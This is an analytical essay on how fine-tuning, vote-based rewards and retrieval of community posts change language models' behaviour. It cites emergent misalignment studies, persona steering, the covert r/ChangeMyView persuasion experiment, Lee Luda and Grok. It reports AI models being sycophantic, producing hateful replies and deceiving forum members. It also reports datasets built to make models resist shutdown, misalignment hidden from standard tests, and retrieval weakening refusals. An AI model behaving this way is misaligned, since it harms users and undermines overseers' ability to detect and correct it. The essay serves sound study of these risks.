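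A reply can also score badly because the model is still doing what it learned to do. The description of the seed vault was a reply to someone who had said they felt bored, so the habit of explaining encyclopaedia topics had apparently carried over into ordinary conversation. Similarly, if a forum-tuned assistant answers a question about chest pain with one of the forum's jokes, it may just be treating every question as a forum post. Such an answer could do harm, but unlike a change of persona, it gives us little reason to expect deceit or cruelty elsewhere.

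In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that a single misalignment rate is a poor measure even without these complications. Most studies use about fifty questions or fewer, and the rate depends on the choice of questions, judge and cut-off. A model that has merely become less capable can also look misaligned.

Their benchmark, released in November 2026, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including abuse, discrimination, deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It leaves out test items on the same subject as the training data and measures coherence, capability and refusals separately. Of its 13 harmful training sets, 12 have a control with the same prompts but good answers.

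Emergent misalignment passes these checks. Across eight open models, the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so neither ordinary fine-tuning nor provocative questions can explain it. But models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways. If that is also true of community-tuned models, a model trained on a polite but bigoted forum could get the same overall score as one trained on a kind but foul-mouthed forum.

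If we exclude the doubtful judgements, much less of the evidence closest to chat logs remains. It is mainly the 10 malicious answers that the researcher identified by hand in the profanity experiment.

### Finding a persona inside the model

Researchers can also look for a change of persona in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into about two million features, then looked for those that had become more active in the misaligned models. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

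Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm, a possible concern for forums where sarcasm is common. However, the toxic persona feature was not very active in the models trained on human-written text, another sign that training had affected them differently.

Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports.

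Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones made no difference. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so this method can't yet preserve that behaviour while preventing its spread.

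Nadaf also compared the persona directions with directions for style, such as formal or casual. The overlap was 0.18, where 1 is complete overlap. This is far more than chance but small, which suggests that a model's tone could change a good deal without much change in its character.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, a model fine-tuned on a forum's conversations might play a courteous receptionist less convincingly than it did before.

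### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a simpler way to find the direction for a trait, which they call a persona vector. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the steps:

1. Prompt a model to answer a set of questions in a way that displays the trait, such as evil, and then in a way that displays its opposite. A judge model discards answers that don't fit.
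2. Feed both sets of answers to the model under study and average its activations over all the words of each set, separately for each layer.
3. Subtract one average from the other: v = h_trait − h_opposite.

We can then measure how far a training text points towards the trait. If h is the model's average activation on that text, its projection on the vector is:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning moves a model along v, the more strongly the model tends to display the trait. They therefore proposed projecting training data onto v to flag suspicious datasets before training. A developer could compare the projections of forum members' replies and the model's own replies to the same posts. If the members' replies pointed much further towards cruelty, training on them would probably push the model in that direction.

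The same vector can limit the shift. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of it to the activations at one layer, so that h becomes h + εv, and stops adding it after training. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, the weights don't have to shift as far towards it to fit the training data. Grant and colleagues found that adding the vector reversed the direction in which the training data would otherwise push the activations.

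They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using evil answers that the model itself had written. A judge scored how evil the fine-tuned models were, from 0 to 100:

| Training answers | Ordinary fine-tuning | Steering during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Intensely evil | 91.7 | 33.3 |

A random vector of the same size barely helped. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil, but it also interfered with learning harmless traits. When every evil answer was in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning produced replies that were 99.4% capitals, and even moderate steering cut this to 50.8%. A developer who wanted a forum's slang without its cruelty might therefore lose much of the slang. Inoculation prompting, which uses an instruction instead of a vector, had a similar drawback.

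*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (August 2025) reported no known method that robustly prevented emergent misalignment without considerable downsides. The capital-letter results suggest that steering still has a considerable downside.

### When a trait stays where it was learned

The instructions that accompany the training text may affect how far a trait spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which influences all its answers, and local personas that particular instructions call up. On this view, changes to the default persona spread widely, while changes to a local persona distant from the default mostly do not spread.

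They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, being sycophantic and cheating on coding tests. They trained a separate copy for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation, giving 120 fine-tuned models in all. To measure how local a behaviour remained, they used:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

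For example, a model that mentioned goblins in 90% of its replies under its training prompt and 30% under the others would have a narrowness of 60 points. Before training, the researchers measured how much each system prompt changed the model's activations compared with having no system prompt. The bigger the change, the narrower the behaviour tended to be after training, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

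They also tested this by training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt much as it would by default, which brought the two personas closer together. Sycophancy the model learned afterwards spread more widely, and its narrowness fell from 26.0 points to 5.6.

Zhao and colleagues didn't train on any community's posts, but if community text works the same way, a developer could reduce the spread of a forum's norms to other tasks by starting each training example with an instruction to speak as a member of that forum. Ghaffari and colleagues' examples named the community, so their adapters might affect unrelated tasks less than adapters trained on unlabelled posts.

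It may be possible to predict the spread without referring to personas. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice, then tested the models on 822 prompts from real users, all of which a model could plausibly answer harmfully. The closer a prompt's activations were to the training data's average before fine-tuning, the more evil the answer was afterwards. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

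The format of the training data mattered here too. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice or chat reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Models that were only prompted to act evil did not show the link with distance, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't switch the whole model to an evil persona.

Zhao's and Li's teams disagree about personas, but both teams' results suggest that the change spreads to other tasks to varying degrees. Conversations on a forum where beginners ask for advice resemble an assistant's everyday work, so bad manners learned there should spread further than those learned from long threads of private jokes.

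The length of training may also matter. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early could have avoided it. After tracking both skills and misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would be such a simple fix. Early stopping would be even harder to apply to a forum's tone, because there is no obvious point at which a model has learned enough of it.

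Ordinary tests can miss a trait that appears only when prompts resemble the training data. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the harmful data, or training on harmless examples afterwards, hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared when prompts resembled the training data. An assistant trained on a forum's chat logs could likewise seem polite in every standard test but become abusive when a user writes like a forum member.

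Reading the training data may not reveal the danger either. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated searches to create 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training examples but cause unexpected behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers examined 64 datasets and correctly predicted a behaviour the data would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%.

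Because the searches favoured surprising datasets, we can't use these figures to estimate how often an ordinary forum's logs would have hidden effects. But a developer who reads a few hundred posts and finds nothing alarming still has good reason to test the model on condolence letters and medical questions.

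## What happens when a model is rewarded for what a community upvotes?

In the imaginary forum where 30 of every 100 replies to beginners open with an insult, fine-tuning on the posts pushes a model towards the same rate, whether or not members approve. Training the model on members' votes could make it less insulting if they consistently downvote the insults, or ruder than the forum if they upvote them.

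We can estimate how strong that push would be. Developers usually train a model to earn high scores from a reward model while penalising it for straying too far from the original. For each reply y to a prompt x, training tries to maximise the average of:

r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, p₀ is the probability the original model gave the reply, p is the new probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible p is proportional to p₀ × e^(r/β). When β is 0.5, the odds of a reply relative to one that scores 0.5 less are multiplied by e, or about 2.7. A model that starts out insulting 30% of beginners would end up insulting 14% if helpful replies scored 0.5 more than insults, and 54% if insults scored 0.5 more. Training on a reward can therefore move a model's rate of insults past the forum's own rate, whereas imitation moves it towards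 that rate.

### How well votes record approval

Votes are evidence of injunctive norms, but very few people cast them. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an early experiment on Reddit, estimates that 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view.

Those few voters also influence one another. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave randomly chosen Reddit posts and comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote, and checked their scores four days later. A single upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no reliable effect on comments. A single downvote cut the final score by 5% for posts and 37% for comments. Reddit ranked comments by score and showed only the top 200 by default, so an early downvote could keep a good comment out of sight.

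Even with a fair count of votes, a model would be rewarded for some qualities that a developer might not want in an assistant. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, GPT-4o labelled 6,785 of 16,000 highly upvoted comments as humorous. It could not identify a reason to upvote another 135, most often because they contained offensive language or personal attacks. Supportive, agreeable and polite comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in most of the subreddits with a clear result. Exceptions include r/askscience, where Park and colleagues found a preference for serious and supportive comments.

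In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) tried to separate the effect of wording on a post's score from the effects of timing, community and the author's reputation, using 11 million posts from 100 subreddits. Clearer writing raised the odds of a high score by about 40% per standard deviation, while toxicity lowered them by only about 5%. Tentative, hedged language also reduced votes, so a model rewarded for winning them might learn to sound more certain than is warranted. The written rules the researchers audited dealt mostly with civility and formatting and gave no guidance on the ways of writing that won votes, so rules and votes seem to reflect different parts of what a community approves of.

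### Turning votes into a reward

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, used Reddit votes to train a reward model and then used that model to train others:

1. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts in 14,000 communities. They labelled a comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's, so a reply to a 50-point comment needed 20 points.
2. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to predict this label from the post, the parent comment, neighbouring replies and the comment itself. They left out the subreddit, the author and the time. On comments it had not seen, the model was right 70.8% of the time.
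3. They had six other open models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, write replies in about 100,000 conversations. The reward model scored each reply, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. The penalty strength was 0.5, as in the example above.

The 40% rule adjusts for the size of the audience, but it's crude. A Reddit comment starts with one point, so a reply to a two-point comment counts as rewarding even if nobody votes on it. One comment that was given this label, "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning," is neatly phrased but tells the reader very little.

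The data contains fewer than 30 comments per community on average, and the reward model's input didn't identify the community. The model learned the general preferences of Reddit users more than any one community's norms.

### The same reward in two settings

Scott and Roberts trained two versions of each model with this reward. One replied to curated chats from the UltraChat dataset, and the other replied to Reddit conversations. Both were rewarded for replies they had written themselves, so even the Reddit version wasn't learning to reproduce members' comments.

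The table shows toxicity, where lower is better, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA, where scores closer to zero are better:

| Model | Toxicity: original | Curated chats | Reddit | Truthfulness: original | Curated chats | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama-8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
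| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

With curated chats, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in the sixth. With Reddit conversations, it rose in three and fell in three. Keeping Reddit text out of the second stage therefore looks safer, although the two smaller Pythia models ended up less toxic with it.

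The other results are harder to interpret:

- **Humour.** Both versions got better at recognising jokes, but the best score was only 0.535, compared with 0.512 for the same model before training. Reddit conversations helped slightly more than curated chats.
- **Bias.** The test compares how probable a model finds stereotyped sentences and sentences that reverse the stereotype. Curated chats moved all six models towards the reversed sentences, and Reddit conversations moved five. Scott and Roberts count this as an improvement, but five of the original models already favoured the reversed sentences, so moving further from zero doesn't obviously make them fairer. Racial bias did not improve with curated chats.
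- **Sycophancy.** Falcon-1B's score fell from 0.482 to 0.383 with curated chats and to 0.182 with Reddit conversations. Llama-8B's rose in both versions, from 0.998 to 1.011 and 1.103. The Pythia models stayed near zero.

### Did the votes make the models less truthful?

Truthfulness fell in all six models trained on curated chats, even though those chats included no Reddit conversations. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy. They considered whether the models had forgotten facts during training, but these models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.01. Their conclusion about the reward is plausible, especially since Reddit voters penalise hedging.

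Scott and Roberts also state that factuality fell consistently in every condition, but their figures don't support this. MMLU scores slipped in all 12 trained models, but TruthfulQA scores improved in the three Pythia models trained on Reddit conversations.

I would not read much into those improvements, however.

The 70-million and one-billion-parameter Pythia models finished with almost identical truthfulness scores (−5.435 and −5.436) and the same bias score (−0.321). Training may have reduced both to similar, uninformative output. As with GPT-4chan, a better TruthfulQA score does not necessarily mean that a model is more honest.

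The experiment also lacks a matched control. Scott and Roberts could have repeated the training on curated chats with a reward model trained on shuffled vote labels. If truthfulness had fallen just as far, the cause would be reinforcement learning with a poor reward, and Reddit's preferences would explain little of the drop. The same control would show whether the votes contributed to the fall in toxicity.

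### One community's votes or everyone's

When Scott and Roberts gave a reward model the subreddit and time of posting, it predicted votes better, and its AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.772. But the language models trained with it did not benefit. Falcon-1B's toxicity rose to 0.100, compared with 0.058 for the original model, and its sycophancy rose to 0.593. Results for Pythia-1B, the only other model they tried, were mixed. Scott and Roberts suggest that the reward model had learned a shortcut, predicting votes from the subreddit and time instead of from the reply itself.

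Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *ComPO* that naming the community can help if the subreddit's name alone doesn't reveal which comment won. They ensured this by pairing comments that answered the same question in the same subreddit. The preferred comment had to have at least twice the other's score despite being posted later, which reduces the advantage of posting early. This produced about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits.

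They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a base model, on the preferred answers. They then used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other one. One model saw the subreddit's name before each question, while another learned from the pooled votes without it. GPT-4 then judged which model's answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit:

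| Subreddits | Named model preferred to pooled model | Wrong name preferred to right name |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The gains are modest but consistent, and giving the model a random subreddit's name made its answers worse. The judge is a weakness, because GPT-4o was poor at recognising valued comments in *VASTU*. Human raters also preferred the named model, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with a larger margin for r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%). However, only 13% of the raters were daily users of the subreddit they judged.

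Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had much less effect, and adding the subreddit's name at that stage made almost no difference except in the history subreddits. The model apparently had to be trained on comparisons between better-liked and less-liked answers before it could learn one community's preferences.

Kumar and colleagues warn that such models could pick up a community's stereotypes and reinforce echo chambers, but they did not test for either. The experiment shows that a model can learn which answers a community favours, but it does not show whether the model becomes more hateful or adopts the community's opinions.

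### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested a model trained on rewarded comments on real people, without telling them. On r/ChangeMyView, members post an opinion and award a delta (∆) to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. After discarding posts that were later deleted, they had 478 observations. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three conditions:

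| Condition | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Generic: the models saw only the post | 16.8% |
| Personalised: they also saw the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| Community-aligned: a model fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9.0% |
| Human members, for comparison | 2.7% |

The community-aligned model was meant to match the forum's style and implicit norms, but it was only about half as persuasive as the generic models. This doesn't show that learning from the community made it less persuasive, because the community-aligned replies all came from GPT-4o, whereas the other conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In every condition, another model picked the best of 16 drafts, so the generic and personalised conditions could draw on the strengths of three models. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap slightly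 (12–23% for generic and 5–14% for community-aligned).

Part of the gap could still be real. The fine-tuned model trained only on comments that had succeeded, much as in the first stage of ComPO. Without failed comments for comparison, it may have learned how persuasive members write but not why their arguments worked.

A model could evidently earn the community's rewards while breaking its rules. The subreddit's moderators explained in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that their rules forbid undisclosed AI comments and that they would have refused permission for the experiment. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the researchers' ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again.

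The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment for harm. Critics replied that the deception was itself harmful. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell University researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argued in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants have to know about potential risks, even low ones. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit's data, without experimenting on its members.

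The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, after public backlash, the university said the results would not be published. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

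## Does showing a model community posts when it answers have the same effect?

Giving a chatbot a community's posts when it answers can change its tone and opinions without any training, but the effect depends on how the system uses the posts. Suppose a beginner asks whether to buy a bicycle helmet, and the system finds an old forum post that reads "helmets are for people who fall off". Some systems send that sentence as the reply. Others add the post to a language model's input along with the question, and the model writes its own answer.

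A system that sends stored messages chooses them by score. Given a conversation x and a database D of stored messages, it works like this:

reply = the message y in D with the highest s(x, y)

Here s is a trained estimate of how well message y would follow conversation x. The system can only send sentences that somebody in the community wrote, so it reproduces their wording exactly, including insults, but not necessarily their frequency. If one message in 10,000 is hateful, a database of 100 million messages contains 10,000 hateful ones, and one of them may score highest as a reply to a question about a minority.

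The design in which a model writes the answer is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the usual steps. Software converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning, finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and passes those documents to the model. The model might then treat the helmet post as evidence and report that some cyclists don't bother with helmets, imitate its style and write a jibe of its own, or treat it as an instruction and follow it.

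### Lee Luda

The best-known system that sent people stored messages was Lee Luda, or Iruda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The startup Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month.

Scatter Lab took its data from two of its earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love analysed people's messages on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging app, to estimate how much affection they felt for each other. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users. It also built a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties, and programmed Luda to take its replies from that database.

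Some of Luda's replies were hateful. Buaeri reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* that when a user asked about lesbians, Luda answered with words such as "disgusting" and "creepy". Luda also said that Black people looked creepy and that disabled people would have to die. In another conversation, which Choi covered in an article on the chatbot's homophobia, Luda said it hated homosexuality because it seemed low-class.

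These replies can't safely be read as the opinions of young Korean women, because of how the chatbot was designed. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that, according to Scatter Lab, the database consisted of separate, independent sentences. Someone who once typed "they look creepy" may have meant the clowns in a horror film, and the remark would then have become racist only when the software paired it with a question about Black people. The reply about homosexuality is harder to explain this way. The messages were also private, many of them between couples, so people wrote them expecting one reader, and no one moderated them or voted on them.

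Scatter Lab had run a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people, collected biased and violent words from their conversations, and banned Luda from using them. Luda then talked to 820,000 people, some of whom deliberately looked for ways around the ban. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, conceded in an interview with Chae (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021) that the word list had been insufficient. Such a list would also miss sentences that are offensive only as answers to particular questions.

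Scatter Lab apologised on January 11, 2021, and suspended the service the next day. Complaints about Luda's language prompted an investigation by South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, but the penalties it imposed on April 28, totalling 103.3 million won (about $93,000), were for eight violations of privacy law. The commission found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. Users had agreed to a clause about "New Service Development" when they logged in, but the commission ruled that this wasn't explicit consent. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that revealed 22 names and 34 locations.

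Accounts differ on whether Luda itself revealed private details. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) describes unintended disclosures. Kim said the company had removed from the reply database all letters and numbers that could identify anyone, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics".

Users who sued Scatter Lab won on June 12, 2025. The Seoul Eastern District Court found that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (roughly $73 to $290), and Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean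 AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

Long before the ruling, the company had rebuilt Luda. It asked users for consent again, and had three people check whether each piece of training data was discriminatory. Most importantly, Luda 2.0, released in October 2022, generated new sentences and could no longer send ones that people had written. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* also describes a model that detected abusive users and a system of penalties for them.

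A chatbot that generates its sentences doesn't quote its database by design, but it can still learn to write contemptuous replies from the same messages. Checking the data therefore probably did more than the switch to generation to make Luda's replies polite. Scatter Lab reported that 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, above its target of 99%. At that rate, someone who received 300 replies would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one that was unsafe, if every reply carried the same risk. Some of Luda's users exchanged that many messages on their first day.

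### Learning from users or repeating them

Journalists compared Luda with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after 16 hours. Users from anonymous forums had baited it into racist remarks, Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler. According to Choi, Tay learned from those users. Kim promised that Luda would not train on its conversations until human labellers had marked what was acceptable, but he also admitted, "We don't know exactly how Tay was trained".

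A bot that repeats a slur when a user tells it to hasn't necessarily learned anything, and may still reply politely to the next person. If it has learned from the exchange, it can use the slur with people who never asked for it. We can't tell which has happened from a screenshot of one conversation, but we can test it by asking the same neutral question from a new account before and after the abuse.

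### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reads posts on the social network X when it writes replies. On July 8, 2025, it named a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas. It then implied that people with such surnames were always behind this kind of thing. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok answered Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

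CBS News reported that users noticed Grok had identified the wrong person and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what looked like the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods.

xAI published its explanation on July 12, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had added some outdated instructions to Grok's input, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI blamed three of them:

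- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok prioritize following the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly. If that is right, the posts served as examples of how to write, and the same instructions would have done little damage in a thread without hateful posts.

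xAI deleted some of Grok's posts, and on the Tuesday evening it froze the bot's account on X, although people could still talk to Grok privately, as Gold noted in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. It removed the three instructions and turned the account back on that Saturday.

Other people's posts may not have been the whole cause. Engadget reported that some of Grok's antisemitic replies came without any prompting. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified". NPR pointed to a different instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI had added it the previous weekend and removed it on the Tuesday. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes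 "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* shows that the revised prompt brought back a version of that instruction, along with a warning to assume that X users' viewpoints are biased.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models like Grok first learn from unfiltered internet text and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce it. On his account, Grok had already learned the hateful content in training. xAI said it had identified the instructions responsible through experiments, but it gave no figures. Testing those instructions on both hateful and friendly threads would have shown how much the posts contributed.

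### When posts in the prompt change the tone

Controlled experiments seem to disagree about whether showing a model toxic posts makes its replies toxic. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models reply in the role of particular social media users. About 5% of the users' comments were toxic. The models rarely wrote toxic replies when they had seen none of a user's comments, but wrote them more often when the prompt included a sample of those comments. The larger models often wrote replies more toxic than the samples, and a small Gemini model's replies seem to have clustered around the most toxic samples.

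*Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) found the opposite in simulated online discussions. Models with safety training did not answer toxic posts with toxicity unless the researchers told them to, while models playing trolls were reliably toxic. The original model in Cima and colleagues' experiment also gave no toxic replies when its prompt included the preceding conversation.

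The results are compatible if the effect depends on whether the model treats the posts as its own words or someone else's. In the first experiment, the model was playing the person who wrote the comments, while in the others it was answering that person. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026) tested this difference directly by presenting harmful answers either as behaviour to continue or as evidence to consult. Broad misalignment rose when the model was supposed to continue the behaviour, and this held for new questions and several prompt templates. Only some models were susceptible, and the effect also depended on the content and the messages' apparent source.

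The earlier arithmetic about kinds of speaker roughly explains why. If a model treats the abusive replies in its prompt as its own earlier words, they are evidence about who is speaking, and the forum regular gains weight as in training. Replies it treats as quotations from other people are not evidence about the speaker, so they leave the regular's weight unchanged.

This also helps explain why Pagan and colleagues could make models' replies harder to detect by adding a user's related posts to the prompt, since the models were writing as that user.

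### When posts change the opinion

A model that treats posts as evidence may avoid picking up their manners but still pick up their opinions. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (October 2026) argues that the more faithfully a model follows retrieved documents, the more likely their mix of stances is to carry over into its answer. Developers want that faithfulness when someone asks about the torque for a pedal, but on a controversial question it gives influence to whoever controls the documents.

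Retrieval can also exaggerate a majority. Suppose 70% of a forum's posts about helmets oppose them, the software retrieves five at random, and the model gives the view that most of those five express. It will then oppose helmets 84% of the time. Real software picks posts that are similar to the question, which could make the sample even more lopsided, because a question such as "aren't helmets pointless?" resembles the posts that agree with it.

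How much carries over depends partly on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always chooses the word it scores highest. Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found that answers matched the ideological language of the retrieved text most closely at moderate temperatures and less closely at low ones. Researchers who test only at a temperature near zero, which makes results easier to repeat, could therefore underestimate the influence of community posts on a chatbot that runs at a higher temperature.

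Small changes to a conversation can also matter. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (June 2026) had models rewrite Reddit conversations, then measured how the rewrites changed the stance that other models simulated for the discussion. On four additional topics, with 300 conversations each, revisions labelled "add" made the tone less polarised in 76.8–86.3% of cases. Revisions labelled "meme" did so in 47.0–62.1%, which is close to chance. The models were simulating participants' views, so an assistant answering in its own voice might shift less.

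*Framing the Narrative* found that models' political stances moved towards the position implied by the user's wording and towards any ideology the user stated. A fair test of retrieved posts therefore has to change the posts while keeping the question exactly the same.

### When posts weaken refusals

Retrieved text can also make a model more likely to help with dangerous requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) compared models with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the models still gave many of the unsafe answers they had given without it, and they also gave new ones. The models' safety ranking mostly stayed the same, with Gemma as the exception.

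A model that is safer than its rivals may still not be safe. Indira Saravanan (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five open models harmful requests under four conditions:

- no documents
- a document containing the harmful answer
- documents on the subject that did not contain the answer
- random, safe documents

Models that behaved well without retrieval did not always behave well with it, and even harmless documents led some models to give unsafe answers. Hawkins and colleagues found a similar side effect when they fine-tuned models on the harmless Dolly instructions.

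The four-condition design would also suit community posts. Researchers could ask a model the same questions with no posts, with posts from the abusive bicycle forum, with posts on the same subjects from a courteous forum (the matched control), and with random posts.

### What a developer can inspect and undo

When posts influence an answer through the prompt, a developer can save the prompt, read the posts and run the question again many times without them. If an insult in the original answer no longer appears, the posts were responsible. This is harder to test with a fine-tuned model, because thousands of posts have each changed the same weights slightly.

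It is also easier to remove a post from the collection than from a fine-tuned model. Once a developer deletes the post, the software can't retrieve it for the next answer, but removing its influence from a fine-tuned model usually means retraining. Deleting Luda's database would have stopped it from sending those 100 million messages, but the model that chose among them had been trained on 9.4 billion. Scatter Lab decided to discard the model as well.

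Retrieved posts also affect only the answers that the software supplies them for. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) cites earlier research in which a modest number of ideologically charged training examples shifted a model's stance even on unrelated subjects. A retrieval system that searches the bicycle forum only for questions about bicycles would not affect the condolence letter.

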